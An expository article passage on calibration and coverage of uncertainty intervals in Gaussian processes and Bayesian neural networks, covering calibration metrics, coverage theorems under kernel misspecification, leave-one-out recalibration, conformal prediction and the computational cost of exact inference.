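# Calibrated uncertainty in Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, and the case for inference over functions

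## Background: predicting with a distribution over functions

Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks are two families of statistical models that predict a probability distribution instead of a single number. Suppose we have pairs of inputs and outputs, such as the settings of a chemical reactor and the yield at each, and want to predict the output at a new input. Most methods fit one function to the pairs and use its value at the new input as the prediction. These two models instead use a collection of functions, weight each by how plausible it is given the data, and return the average and spread of their predictions.

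Gaussian processes have a reputation for trustworthy spreads. The calculation is exact for numerical outputs with Gaussian noise, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of observations. Neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, can handle far larger datasets, but Bayesian versions rely on approximations. Researchers disagree about how much those approximations degrade the results, and about whether to do inference over the weights or directly over the functions they produce. Comparing these methods requires a definition of a trustworthy spread, and the usual one is calibration.

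### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 90% intervals for a thousand predictions, about 900 should contain the true value. The fraction of intervals that contain the true value is their coverage. Coverage below the stated level means the model is overconfident, and coverage above it means the intervals are wider than they need to be. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) distinguishes coverage, which is checked at one chosen level, from calibration, which concerns every level. For example, a model's 90% intervals can have the right coverage while its 50% intervals are too narrow.

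For numerical outcomes, the probability integral transform (PIT) checks all levels together. The PIT value is F(y), where y is the outcome that occurred and F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of an outcome at or below any value. An outcome at the forecast's median gives 0.5, and an outcome in the top 5% of the forecast gives a value above 0.95. If every forecast matches the true distribution, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. The share of values between 0.05 and 0.95 is the coverage of the central 90% interval. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain how to read other histogram shapes. A U shape often points to forecasts that are too narrow, since too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump in the middle indicates forecasts that are too wide,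 and a slope indicates bias.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does a similar job for classification, where the output is a category and the model gives its chosen category a probability, its confidence. The analyst sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with the fraction correct in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number nₘ of predictions in bin m:

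ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

If a model makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and gets 70 right, then makes 100 at 60% and gets 60 right, its ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. ECE depends on how the predictions are binned, and Haußmann and colleagues warn that it can mask subtle failures. It can also mask large ones. For example, suppose one bin contains 100 predictions at 75% confidence, of which 85 are correct, and 100 at 85% confidence, of which 75 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero, even though the more confident predictions are less often correct.

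A forecast can pass all of these tests and still be of little use. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. For each one, they drew a number μ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. Here μ can represent the state of the atmosphere that day. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' PIT histograms were essentially flat. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes, and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%. But the climatological intervals were 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, because they used no information about the particular day.

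The climatological 90% interval always runs from about −2.33 to 2.33. It contains the outcome 98% of the time on a day with μ = 0, but only 63% of the time on a day with μ = 2. The 90% coverage is an average over days, and coverage on a particular day, or in a particular region of the input space, can be very different. Gneiting and colleagues also tested a forecaster, devised by Hamill in 2001, who randomly issues a forecast that is too high, too low or too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors nearly cancel, and the 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes.

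What the climatological forecast lacks is sharpness, the concentration of the predictive distribution. Log-likelihood rewards sharpness and calibration together. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. For a Gaussian forecast with mean m and variance s² it is

log p(y) = −½ log(2πs²) − (y − m)² / (2s²)

A small s² raises the score when y falls close to m and lowers it steeply when y falls far away. Log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. In the simulation, the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 1.41 for the ideal forecaster, 1.52 for Hamill's and 1.75 for the climatological one. This ranked them correctly, which coverage could not do. However, one outcome far out in the tail can dominate the average. Because the score depends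 on both m and s², a model can also score better than a rival through better point predictions while its uncertainty is no better.

### Noise and epistemic uncertainty

An output may vary even when the input stays the same, because instruments are imprecise or because conditions that nobody recorded differ between trials. This is noise, which the literature also calls aleatoric uncertainty, and further observations do not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which function is right, and it shrinks as data accumulate. For a model with a distribution over functions f given data D, the law of total variance adds the two up:

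Var(y | x, D) = E[ Var(y | x, f) ] + Var( E[y | x, f] )

The outer average and outer variance on the right are over f. E[Var(y | x, f)] is the noise that would remain if f were known, and Var(E[y | x, f]) is the epistemic part, which measures how much the expected output at x varies across functions.

Two coins illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A gambler who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and counted 5,000 heads gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. A second gambler, who knows only that a coin has the same face on both sides and is equally likely to be all heads or all tails, also gives 50%. Over many such coins, both gamblers are calibrated. The second gambler could remove the uncertainty by looking at the coin, but the first could not. Coverage, ECE and log-likelihood on single outcomes therefore test the total uncertainty but not how it is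 split between the two kinds, even though a decision about where to collect more data depends on the epistemic part.

The split also depends on the model. A die roll is pure noise to a model that ignores how the die leaves the hand, but Haußmann and colleagues point out that a model with enough microscopic detail can largely predict it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore treats the split as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

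### Bayes' rule for functions

Both families of model get their distribution over functions from Bayes' rule:

p(f | D) = p(D | f) · p(f) / p(D)

The prior p(f) describes which functions are plausible before any data are observed. The likelihood p(D | f) is the probability of the observed outputs, including their noise, if f is the true function. The posterior p(f | D) is the product of the two divided by the marginal likelihood p(D), which is the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior. In *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) suggest picturing the noise-free case as drawing functions at random from the prior and discarding those that don't pass through the data. The remaining functions are draws from the posterior.

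A prediction at a new input x averages over the posterior,

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, f) · p(f | D) df,

and a 90% interval for y comes from this averaged distribution. Nothing in the rule guarantees that such an interval has 90% coverage. The posterior is the right answer to the question that the prior and likelihood pose, and if they misdescribe the world the intervals can be wrong. A function also has infinitely many values, so p(f) is shorthand, and a model has to make the rule workable with finitely many numbers.

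### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. This makes prediction a finite computation, because to predict at one input the modeller needs only the joint distribution of the function values at that input and at the training inputs.

Two ingredients specify a GP. One is a mean function, which modellers usually set to zero. The other is the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A standard choice, the squared exponential kernel, is

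k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2)

Function values at nearby inputs have covariance close to 1, and those at inputs several units apart are almost independent, so random draws from this prior are smooth curves that vary over a distance of about one unit. Replacing (x − x′)² with (x − x′)²/ℓ² changes that distance to ℓ, the length-scale.

Suppose that there are n observations with Gaussian noise of variance σ². Write y for the column of observed outputs, K for the n × n matrix of covariances among the training inputs, I for the identity matrix, and k(x) for the column of covariances between the new input x and each training input. Conditioning one Gaussian on another then gives the posterior for f(x), which is Gaussian with

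mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. The variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the amount the observations remove. This variance is only the epistemic part, so the variance of a new noisy measurement is larger by σ².

With two observations, the posterior variance can be calculated by hand. This example uses the squared exponential kernel above, noise variance 0.01, and observations at x = −1 and x = 1. The covariance between the two function values is exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, so K + σ²I has 1.01 on its diagonal and 0.135 off it. At x = 0, both entries of k(x) equal exp(−½) ≈ 0.607, so the observations reduce the prior variance of 1 by 2 × 0.607² / (1.01 + 0.135) ≈ 0.64, leaving 0.36. The same calculation at other inputs gives the following.

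| Input x | Posterior variance of f(x) | 90% interval for f(x) | 90% interval for a new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (observed) | 0.010 | mean ± 0.16 | mean ± 0.23 |
| 0 (between the observations) | 0.36 | mean ± 0.98 | mean ± 1.00 |
| 2 (one unit beyond) | 0.63 | mean ± 1.31 | mean ± 1.32 |
| 4 (three units beyond) | 1.00 | mean ± 1.64 | mean ± 1.65 |

At an observed input, the variance falls to about the variance of the measurement noise. The variance is larger at x = 2 than at x = 0 because only one observation lies one unit from x = 2, compared with two for x = 0. At x = 4, the function value has a covariance of only 0.011 with the nearest observation, so the posterior is close to the prior.

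With the kernel and noise level fixed, the predicted mean depends on the observed outputs y, but the variance depends only on the input locations. If both measurements in the example equal 1, the predicted mean at x = 0 is 1.06. If they are 3 and −3, the mean is 0. The variance is 0.36 in both cases, even though a change of six units over a distance of two is extremely surprising under a prior with standard deviation 1.

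The surprise does show up in the marginal likelihood, which a GP also delivers in closed form:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The log marginal likelihood is −2.7 for the measurements (1, 1) and −12.1 for (3, −3), so the first pair has about 12,000 times the probability density of the second. Practitioners commonly choose the length-scale, the noise level and the overall variance of the kernel by maximising the log marginal likelihood, and the measured values influence the width of the intervals through this choice.

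Rasmussen and Williams show how much the settings matter, using data generated from a GP with length-scale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. They fixed the length-scale at a wrong value and chose the remaining settings by maximizing the marginal likelihood. With a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise dropped to 0.00005, the curve passed through every point, and the error bars grew rapidly away from the data. With a length-scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89 and accounted for most of the variation. The same observations thus gave very different splits between epistemic uncertainty and noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative, but a modeller with real data has no guarantee that any setting of the chosen kernel is true.

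The variance of 1.00 at x = 4 is also an assumption, since it comes from the kernel and no observation affects it. Haußmann and colleagues fitted a GP and three network-based methods to a one-dimensional toy problem. All four had close to nominal coverage inside the range of the training inputs. When the test included inputs beyond that range, the coverage of all four, including the GP, clearly departed from nominal. A single toy function cannot establish how often this happens, but it does refute the idea that intervals that widen away from the data must be calibrated there.

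### Bayesian neural networks

A neural network with one input and one hidden layer computes

f(x, w) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ h(aⱼ + uⱼx)

where h is a fixed nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent, the sum runs over the hidden units, and w stands for all the weights b, vⱼ, aⱼ and uⱼ together. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of w. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over w instead. The modeller chooses a prior p(w), often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior

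p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

Predictions average over every setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

This integral is the Bayesian model average. One can approximate it by drawing weight settings from the posterior, running the network once with each, and averaging the predictive distributions. Where the settings give different outputs, the average is wider, and the extra width is the network's epistemic uncertainty.

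The approach dates from the early 1990s. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs and used the marginal likelihood to compare models. Neal used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method whose draws converge to the exact posterior, in his thesis *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, which he published as a book in 1996. He also named two difficulties that remain: a prior over weights has no obvious relation to what anyone knows about the problem, and the integral over the posterior takes a great deal of computation.

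A distribution over weights induces a distribution over functions, because each setting of the weights defines a function. Wilson's lecture slides *Gaussian Processes* (2026) illustrate this with the straight line f(x) = w₀ + w₁x, whose intercept and slope are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Each draw of the two weights gives a line, and many draws give a fan of lines. The value at x has mean 0 and variance 1 + x², and the values at x and x′ have covariance 1 + xx′. Since sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, this distribution over lines is a GP with kernel 1 + xx′. For any model that is linear in its weights, inference over the weights (weight space) and inference over the functions they produce (function space) give identical predictions.

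In a neural network, the weights uⱼ and aⱼ sit inside h, and the outputs of the hidden units multiply further weights. We can still sample from the induced prior over functions by drawing weights and plotting the network's output, but this prior is not Gaussian at finite width. Under suitable priors on the weights, it approaches a GP as the hidden layer's width goes to infinity. The map from weights to functions is also many-to-one. Exchanging two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and with the hyperbolic tangent, so does flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit. In a network with ten hidden units, a typical function therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent weight settings.

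The same nonlinearity rules out a closed form for the posterior. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the logarithm of p(D | w) · p(w) is a quadratic function of w, and the exponential of such a quadratic is a Gaussian whose mean and covariance one can write down. A network with just two weights already breaks this. Let f(x) = v·u·x, with a standard Gaussian prior on u and v, and a single observation y = 1 at x = 1 with noise variance 0.01. The logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

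−(1 − uv)² / 0.02 − (u² + v²) / 2

which contains the fourth-order term u²v². It has two separate peaks, near u = v = 0.995 and near u = v = −0.995, and both correspond to the same line. By symmetry the posterior mean of the weights is u = v = 0. A modeller who plugged that mean into the network would predict 0 everywhere, a function that the data all but exclude, while the average over the posterior of the functions themselves has a slope close to 1.

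Larger networks have many such peaks and ridges, and the marginal likelihood p(D) becomes an integral with as many dimensions as there are weights, which has no closed-form solution. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the posterior as intractable for all but the simplest networks. Users of BNNs therefore either draw samples from the posterior, which takes a lot of computation, or approximate it with a simpler distribution, most often a single Gaussian around one peak.

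## Proofs and tests of when Gaussian process intervals are calibrated

Exact Bayesian 90% intervals have 90% coverage on average if the true function is a random draw from the prior, and the proof takes a few lines.

### Average coverage when the prior is true

Imagine an experiment with two steps. A computer draws a function f from the prior, then generates a dataset D from f, adding noise as the likelihood prescribes. An analyst who sees only D computes the exact posterior and reports an interval C(D) that holds 90% of the posterior probability for f(x), the function's value at some input x. Among all the runs that produce a given dataset D, the posterior is the actual distribution of f. So for every D,

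P( f(x) ∈ C(D) | D ) = 0.9

and averaging over datasets gives

P( f(x) ∈ C(D) ) = E[ P( f(x) ∈ C(D) | D ) ] = E[0.9] = 0.9

The result is exact for any number of observations and any input, and the same argument works for other levels and for intervals around a new noisy measurement.

The proof holds for any Bayesian model whose posterior is computed exactly, including a Bayesian neural network. In practice, a GP has the advantage that software can compute its posterior exactly when the noise is Gaussian. The modeller can also see the prior's main assumptions from the kernel, whereas with a prior over network weights they usually have to sample functions to see what it implies.

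The guarantee is an average over functions, so coverage for a particular function can be very different. Suppose the prior for f(x) is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and we take one measurement y of f(x) with noise variance 0.25. The posterior has mean 0.8y and variance 0.2, so the 90% interval is 0.8y ± 0.74. If we hold f(x) fixed and repeat the measurement many times, the coverage depends on the true value of f(x).

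| True value of f(x) | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 44% |

The posterior mean pulls every measurement towards zero, which helps when the true value is near zero and hurts when it is far away. True values beyond ±3 occur in only about one in 370 draws from the prior, so the poor coverage there hardly affects the average coverage. But if the true value is 4, the interval contains it in only 44% of repeated studies.

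Frequentist coverage is coverage for a fixed function over repeated datasets. It matters because a user normally has one real function, such as the yield of one reactor, that was not drawn from a prior.

### Fitting the scale of the kernel

The proof also requires the modeller to fix the prior before seeing the data. It does not apply when the modeller chooses the kernel settings by marginal likelihood, even if the true function came from a kernel in the chosen family, because this uses the same observations twice and then treats the estimated settings as known. Putting a prior on the settings and averaging over them restores the guarantee, provided that the true function is a draw from this larger prior.

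The simplest setting to fit is the overall scale s, which multiplies the kernel by s². For n noise-free observations y with covariance matrix K, the marginal likelihood is highest at

s² = yᵀK⁻¹y / n

The scale s can be fitted in a noise-free version of the two-point example from the background section, with a squared exponential kernel and observations at x = −1 and x = 1. If the outputs are 1 and 1, the fitted s is 0.94 and the 90% interval at x = 0 is the mean ± 0.9. If they are 3 and −3, s is 3.23 and the interval is the mean ± 3.1. Fitting the scale therefore lets surprising data widen the intervals, whereas a fixed kernel gives the same width whatever the outputs are.

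Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, studied how much protection this gives. They consider one fixed function and noise-free observations that fill a region more and more densely. The kernel is a Matérn kernel or similar, which means that random draws have only a limited number of derivatives, and the modeller fits only the scale. The fitted scale then responds to the function's smoothness. If the kernel has smoothness α and the function has smoothness β ≤ α in d dimensions, the fitted scale changes with n roughly as

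n^((α − β)/d − 1/2)

A function about as rough as draws from the prior has β = α − d/2, which makes the exponent zero, so the scale stabilizes. For rougher functions the scale grows and widens the intervals, and for smoother ones it shrinks.

Their main result is that, when the scale is fitted to the data, the ratio of the actual error to the posterior standard deviation grows no faster than √n, however wrong the assumed smoothness. They call this "slow" overconfidence because a model with a fixed scale can become much more overconfident. But the bound allows the ratio to grow tenfold between 100 and 10,000 observations, so it does not guarantee calibrated intervals. For many functions the ratio will stay well below the bound. The analysis does not cover fitting the length-scale, which most users also do.

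### Fitting the smoothness or the length-scale

The main results on the other settings use the Gaussian white noise model, an idealised form of regression. It represents a function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, and the analyst observes the coefficient θᵢ of each wave with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/n. The theorems concern a ball of functions around the posterior mean, rather than an interval at each input. The ball contains every function within some distance of the mean, with the distance chosen so that the ball holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability.

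Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, gave θᵢ a Gaussian prior with variance i^(−1−2α), so that a larger α means smoother functions, and chose α by marginal likelihood. Earlier work had shown that no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can guarantee coverage for functions of every smoothness while keeping its sets as small as each function's smoothness would allow.

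Szabó and colleagues constructed functions, which they call "inconvenient truths", for which the Bayesian ball fails. The coefficients of these functions shrink steadily except for long gaps where they are exactly zero. At any noise level, the analyst can make out coefficients only up to some frequency. If that frequency falls at the end of a gap, the visible part of the function looks smoother than the whole. The marginal likelihood then favours too large an α, and the ball is too small. Along a sequence of ever lower noise levels, coverage tends to zero, even if the analyst enlarges the ball by any constant factor.

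The same paper has a positive theorem for functions with a "polished tail". These satisfy, for all N above some threshold,

Σ_{i ≥ N} θᵢ² ≤ L₀ · Σ_{i = N}^{ρN} θᵢ²

for fixed constants L₀ and ρ. In words, the energy at all frequencies above N is at most a fixed multiple of the energy in the block just above N, so nothing large can hide far out. For these functions, a ball enlarged by a suitable constant contains the truth with probability tending to 1. Almost every draw from any of the priors has a polished tail, so anyone who believes one of the priors should accept the condition too. This is consistent with the average-coverage proof, in which the inconvenient truths have probability zero.

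Even in the positive theorem, the coverage of 95% balls tends to 1 rather than 95%, and only after the enlargement. Nickl (2014), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, noted this and contrasted it with models that have a fixed number of parameters, where under standard conditions credible sets approach their nominal coverage as data accumulate.

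Failures are much more common with the squared exponential kernel. In *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, Hadji and Szabó (2019) used a close approximation to this kernel in the white noise model, with prior variances that fall exponentially with frequency, and chose the length-scale by marginal likelihood. Coverage tends to zero as the noise shrinks for every "self-similar" function, meaning one whose squared coefficients all lie between two fixed multiples of i^(−1−2β) for some β. This happens even if the credible ball is enlarged by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n).

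This happens because the fitted length-scale is too long, so the model smooths too much and its ball shrinks faster than any valid ball could. The average-coverage proof still holds, because draws from this prior are extremely smooth, unlike self-similar functions. Hadji and Szabó prove that a ball enlarged by a constant covers the true function if the function's coefficients fall exponentially.

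They also tested ordinary regression with the exact squared exponential kernel. The true function was the rougher type and the noise variance was 0.5. They repeated the experiment 100 times to measure the coverage of 95% intervals at three inputs. They compared the standard method with two modifications, one that widens every interval by a factor of log n and another that multiplies the fitted inverse length-scale by log n, which makes the model less smooth.

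| | Standard, n = 100 | Standard, n = 1,000 | Shorter length-scale, n = 1,000 | Widened intervals, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at x = 0.25 | 84% | 57% | 97% | 100% |
| Coverage at the function's peak | 1% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Coverage at x = 0.75 | 98% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Average width | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 1.25 |

With the standard method, coverage at x = 0.25 got worse with more data, because the intervals narrowed faster than the error fell. Shortening the length-scale fixed coverage at two of the three inputs but left it at 50% at the peak. Widening the intervals worked at all three, but made them about seven times as wide as the standard ones.

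Correct coverage is easier to get for a single summary of the function, such as its integral, because errors at different inputs partly cancel. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) gives a coverage theorem for integrals estimated from noisy observations. If the bias is negligible compared with the sampling error, the worst-case coverage over a class of smooth functions is at least the nominal level in the limit. Coverage becomes exact if the posterior standard deviation also matches the true sampling error.

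### Tests with a wrong kernel and on benchmark functions

*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (Rivera, 2026) simulates the common mistake of assuming a function is smoother than it is. Rivera drew true functions from GPs on a unit square, always fitted a squared exponential kernel by maximum likelihood, and measured the coverage of 95% intervals over 1,000 repetitions. The true kernel was either squared exponential or Matérn with smoothness ν, where a lower ν means a rougher function. The table gives results for a prediction near the centre of the square, with observations on a regular grid.

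| True kernel | Coverage, 36 observations | Coverage, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (correct) | 91% | 94% |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 84% | 88% |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 76% | 82% |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 62% | 63% |

When the kernel is correct, the shortfall comes from estimating the settings from few data and mostly disappears by 100 observations. For the roughest functions, the extra observations made almost no difference. A squared exponential kernel cannot reproduce fine-scale roughness, so the maximum likelihood fit attributes some of it to measurement noise, and the epistemic variance comes out too small. Rasmussen and Williams produced the same confusion between signal and noise by fixing too long a length-scale.

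Rivera also gives a theorem about the prediction error, which he splits into the error of the best predictor under the true kernel and an excess that comes from weighting the observations wrongly. According to the theorem, when the assumed smoothness is wrong, the excess tends to a positive constant as observations fill the region. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with results that Hadji and Szabó review, in which a squared exponential prior with a suitable length-scale converges to rough functions at nearly the best possible rate. The total error vanishes in those results, so the excess, which cannot be larger, should vanish too. The simulations support the weaker conclusion that the excess stays large relative to the model's predicted variance.

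Undercoverage can also occur when the function is very smooth. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports a test on a two-dimensional system where the function to learn was quadratic. Kernels of the squared exponential type explained about 91% of the variance, but their 95% intervals covered only about 34% of the test points. A Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 had larger errors but covered 74.5%. This is a single small system, but choosing the kernel by accuracy would have led to one of the worst calibrated.

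Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, found a similar conflict on the Goldstein–Price function, a standard two-dimensional test case. They fitted a GP with a Matérn kernel to 150 noise-free observations and tested it on 1,500 new inputs. They measured calibration by the largest gap between the distribution of the PIT values and a uniform distribution. They also scored a random sample of other kernel settings. The maximum likelihood settings gave accurate but poorly calibrated predictions.

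In a broader experiment, Pion and Vazquez used six test functions, with 20 observations per input dimension, 4,000 test points and 100 repetitions. The 90% intervals covered between 85% and 93% of the test points on five of the functions, and essentially all of them on the sixth. These errors are much smaller than those in the theorems and in Rivera's hardest case, and the intervals are sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide. In *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers often wrongly assume GPs are very robust to overfitting. They describe maximum likelihood as effective but brittle, at risk of generalising poorly when its assumptions fail.

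### Recalibration with leave-one-out errors

One way to repair the intervals is to keep the GP's predictions and correct their spread using errors the model has actually made. The errors at the training inputs are no use for this. A GP fitted to noise-free data passes through every observation, so its error there is zero and its coverage is always 100%. Leave-one-out recalibration instead removes each observation i in turn, predicts it from the others, and computes the standardised error

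rᵢ = (yᵢ − mean₋ᵢ) / sd₋ᵢ

where mean₋ᵢ and sd₋ᵢ come from the GP without observation i. If the model is calibrated, the rᵢ should look roughly like draws from a standard Gaussian. A typical size of 2 would mean that the intervals are about half as wide as they should be.

Pion and Vazquez's BCR-GP fits a distribution with adjustable scale and tail weight to the leave-one-out errors and uses it in place of the Gaussian. Because the fit is uncertain, the method deliberately widens its intervals by an amount the user sets. It has no model-independent guarantee. It relies on the chosen family of distributions fitting the errors, and on leave-one-out errors resembling the errors at new inputs.

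Rivera's correction is similar but varies across the input space. He takes the ratio of squared errors on held-out observations to the model's predicted variance, smooths it over nearby inputs, and multiplies the model's variance by the result. He also uses wider tails than a Gaussian when the errors require them. For the roughest functions and 100 observations on a grid, this raised coverage from 63–69% to 86–88%. When the kernel was correct, coverage overshot to 99%, with intervals 53% to 70% wider than the uncorrected ones.

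### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces assumptions about the function with an assumption about how the data arose. Suppose an analyst fits a GP to some of the data and sets aside 99 other observations. For each of the 99, the analyst computes a score, the absolute error divided by the GP's standard deviation. A new observation from the same source will have a score too. If all 100 observations are independent draws from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, ignoring ties. The probability that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%. If q is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, the interval

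mean(x) ± q · sd(x)

contains the new observation with probability exactly 90%. It does not matter whether the kernel is right. If the GP's standard deviations are three times too small, the scores are three times too large, and q makes up the difference.

Setting observations aside leaves the GP fewer to learn from. Full conformal prediction avoids this by computing leave-one-out scores on all the data plus a candidate value for the new output. The interval consists of the candidates whose scores are not unusual compared with the rest. The coverage argument requires the procedure to treat the new observation like all the others, and Pion and Vazquez point out that choosing the kernel settings on the training observations alone breaks this condition.

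They measured the effect on the six-dimensional Hartmann6 function, using a conformal method that produces a whole predictive distribution. Average coverage matched the target when the settings came from an independent dataset but fell below it when the data was reused, especially for small datasets. The shortfall nearly vanished beyond about 120 observations. Splitting 60 observations evenly between choosing the settings and making predictions raised the root mean squared error from 0.30 to 1.03.

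Pion and Vazquez therefore reused the data in their main comparison, so the exact guarantee no longer holds. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals on the six functions.

| Function (input dimensions) | GP | BCR-GP | Full conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price (2) | 85% | 89% | 87% |
| Ackley (4) | 90% | 92% | 87% |
| Hartman (3) | 93% | 92% | 89% |
| Dixon–Price (4) | 87% | 90% | 87% |
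| Rosenbrock (6) | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| Branin (2) | 100% | 94% | 90% |

The repairs helped most where the GP was most miscalibrated. On the Branin function, full conformal prediction reached 90% coverage with intervals half as wide as the GP's. On the Ackley function, where the plain GP already had 90% coverage, the same method reduced coverage to 87%.

Even when the conformal guarantee holds exactly, it is an average over training sets and over new inputs that resemble the training inputs. Pion and Vazquez give an example in which such an average hides large errors. Let the true function equal a constant c at every x between 0 and 1, and let the forecast at x be a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean c + Φ⁻¹(x), where Φ⁻¹(x) is the standard Gaussian quantile at x. The forecast is far too low near x = 0 and far too high near x = 1. Over uniformly distributed inputs, its PIT values are exactly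 uniform, so it is perfectly calibrated by that test. Its 90% intervals contain c exactly when x is between 0.05 and 0.95. If all future inputs fall below 0.05, coverage drops from 90% to zero.

This matters for some of the most common uses of GPs. Bayesian optimisation, for example, uses the model to choose the next input, often where there are few data, so new inputs do not resemble the old ones. Rivera notes a similar problem in geostatistics and computer experiments, where the inputs are usually fixed by design and the user wants a prediction at one particular location. The observations are then not exchangeable with the new one, and a guarantee that averages over locations would not ensure coverage at that location anyway.

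### Coverage theorems and real data

People working with real data have one function and one dataset. *Kernel Model Validation* (2025) addresses what coverage they should attach to a GP's credible region in that case and how to check it. A theorem can help rule out a method. For example, Hadji and Szabó's result is a good reason not to rely on a squared exponential kernel with a fitted length-scale when the function may be rough, and to expect that more data will not solve the problem.

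A theorem that proves intervals are calibrated is harder to use, because the analyst often cannot check its conditions. The polished tail condition concerns all frequencies, including those hidden by noise. Two functions that agree on every visible frequency produce nearly the same data, yet one may have a polished tail and the other may not. Szabó and colleagues conclude that any such set must extrapolate to parts of the truth that the data do not reveal. The theorems also describe limits of large n or low noise, and their constants are often too loose to determine how much to widen an interval at n = 150.

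Bayesian inference can need such conditions even without a GP or a prior over functions. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, studied a form of Bayesian inference in which the user specifies only a rule for predicting future observations from past ones, instead of a prior and a likelihood. They proved that its credible sets can have coverage arbitrarily close to zero if the rule misses relevant features of the process that generated the data.

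Users can check average coverage over inputs. A single observation cannot refute a Gaussian forecast, as Pion and Vazquez note, because a Gaussian gives some probability density to every value. But with 1,500 independent test inputs, the measured coverage of a calibrated 90% interval has a standard error of only 0.8 percentage points, so a true coverage of 85% would be easy to detect. The result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test set, and it does not show how the errors are distributed across those inputs unless the test set is large enough to divide by region.

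## What exact Gaussian process inference costs

Most of the results above concern exact posteriors. Computing these becomes difficult beyond about ten thousand observations, and users turn to approximations that change the error bars as well as the predictions.

### Memory and time

The formulas for the posterior mean and variance contain the inverse of K + σ²I. With n observations, the covariance matrix K has n² entries, and each takes eight bytes in double precision. The standard method, Cholesky decomposition, factorises K + σ²I into a triangular matrix and its transpose, using about n³/3 arithmetic operations. The last column of the table assumes a processor that completes 10¹² operations per second.

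| Observations | Memory for K | Operations | Time for one factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 seconds |
| 100,000 | 80 GB | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 6 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 days |

Fitting the kernel by marginal likelihood needs a new factorisation for every setting tried, because a new length-scale changes the entries of K. A search with 100 steps therefore takes about 100 times as long as a single factorisation. After the factorisation, predicting the mean at a new input takes about n operations, and predicting the variance takes about n².

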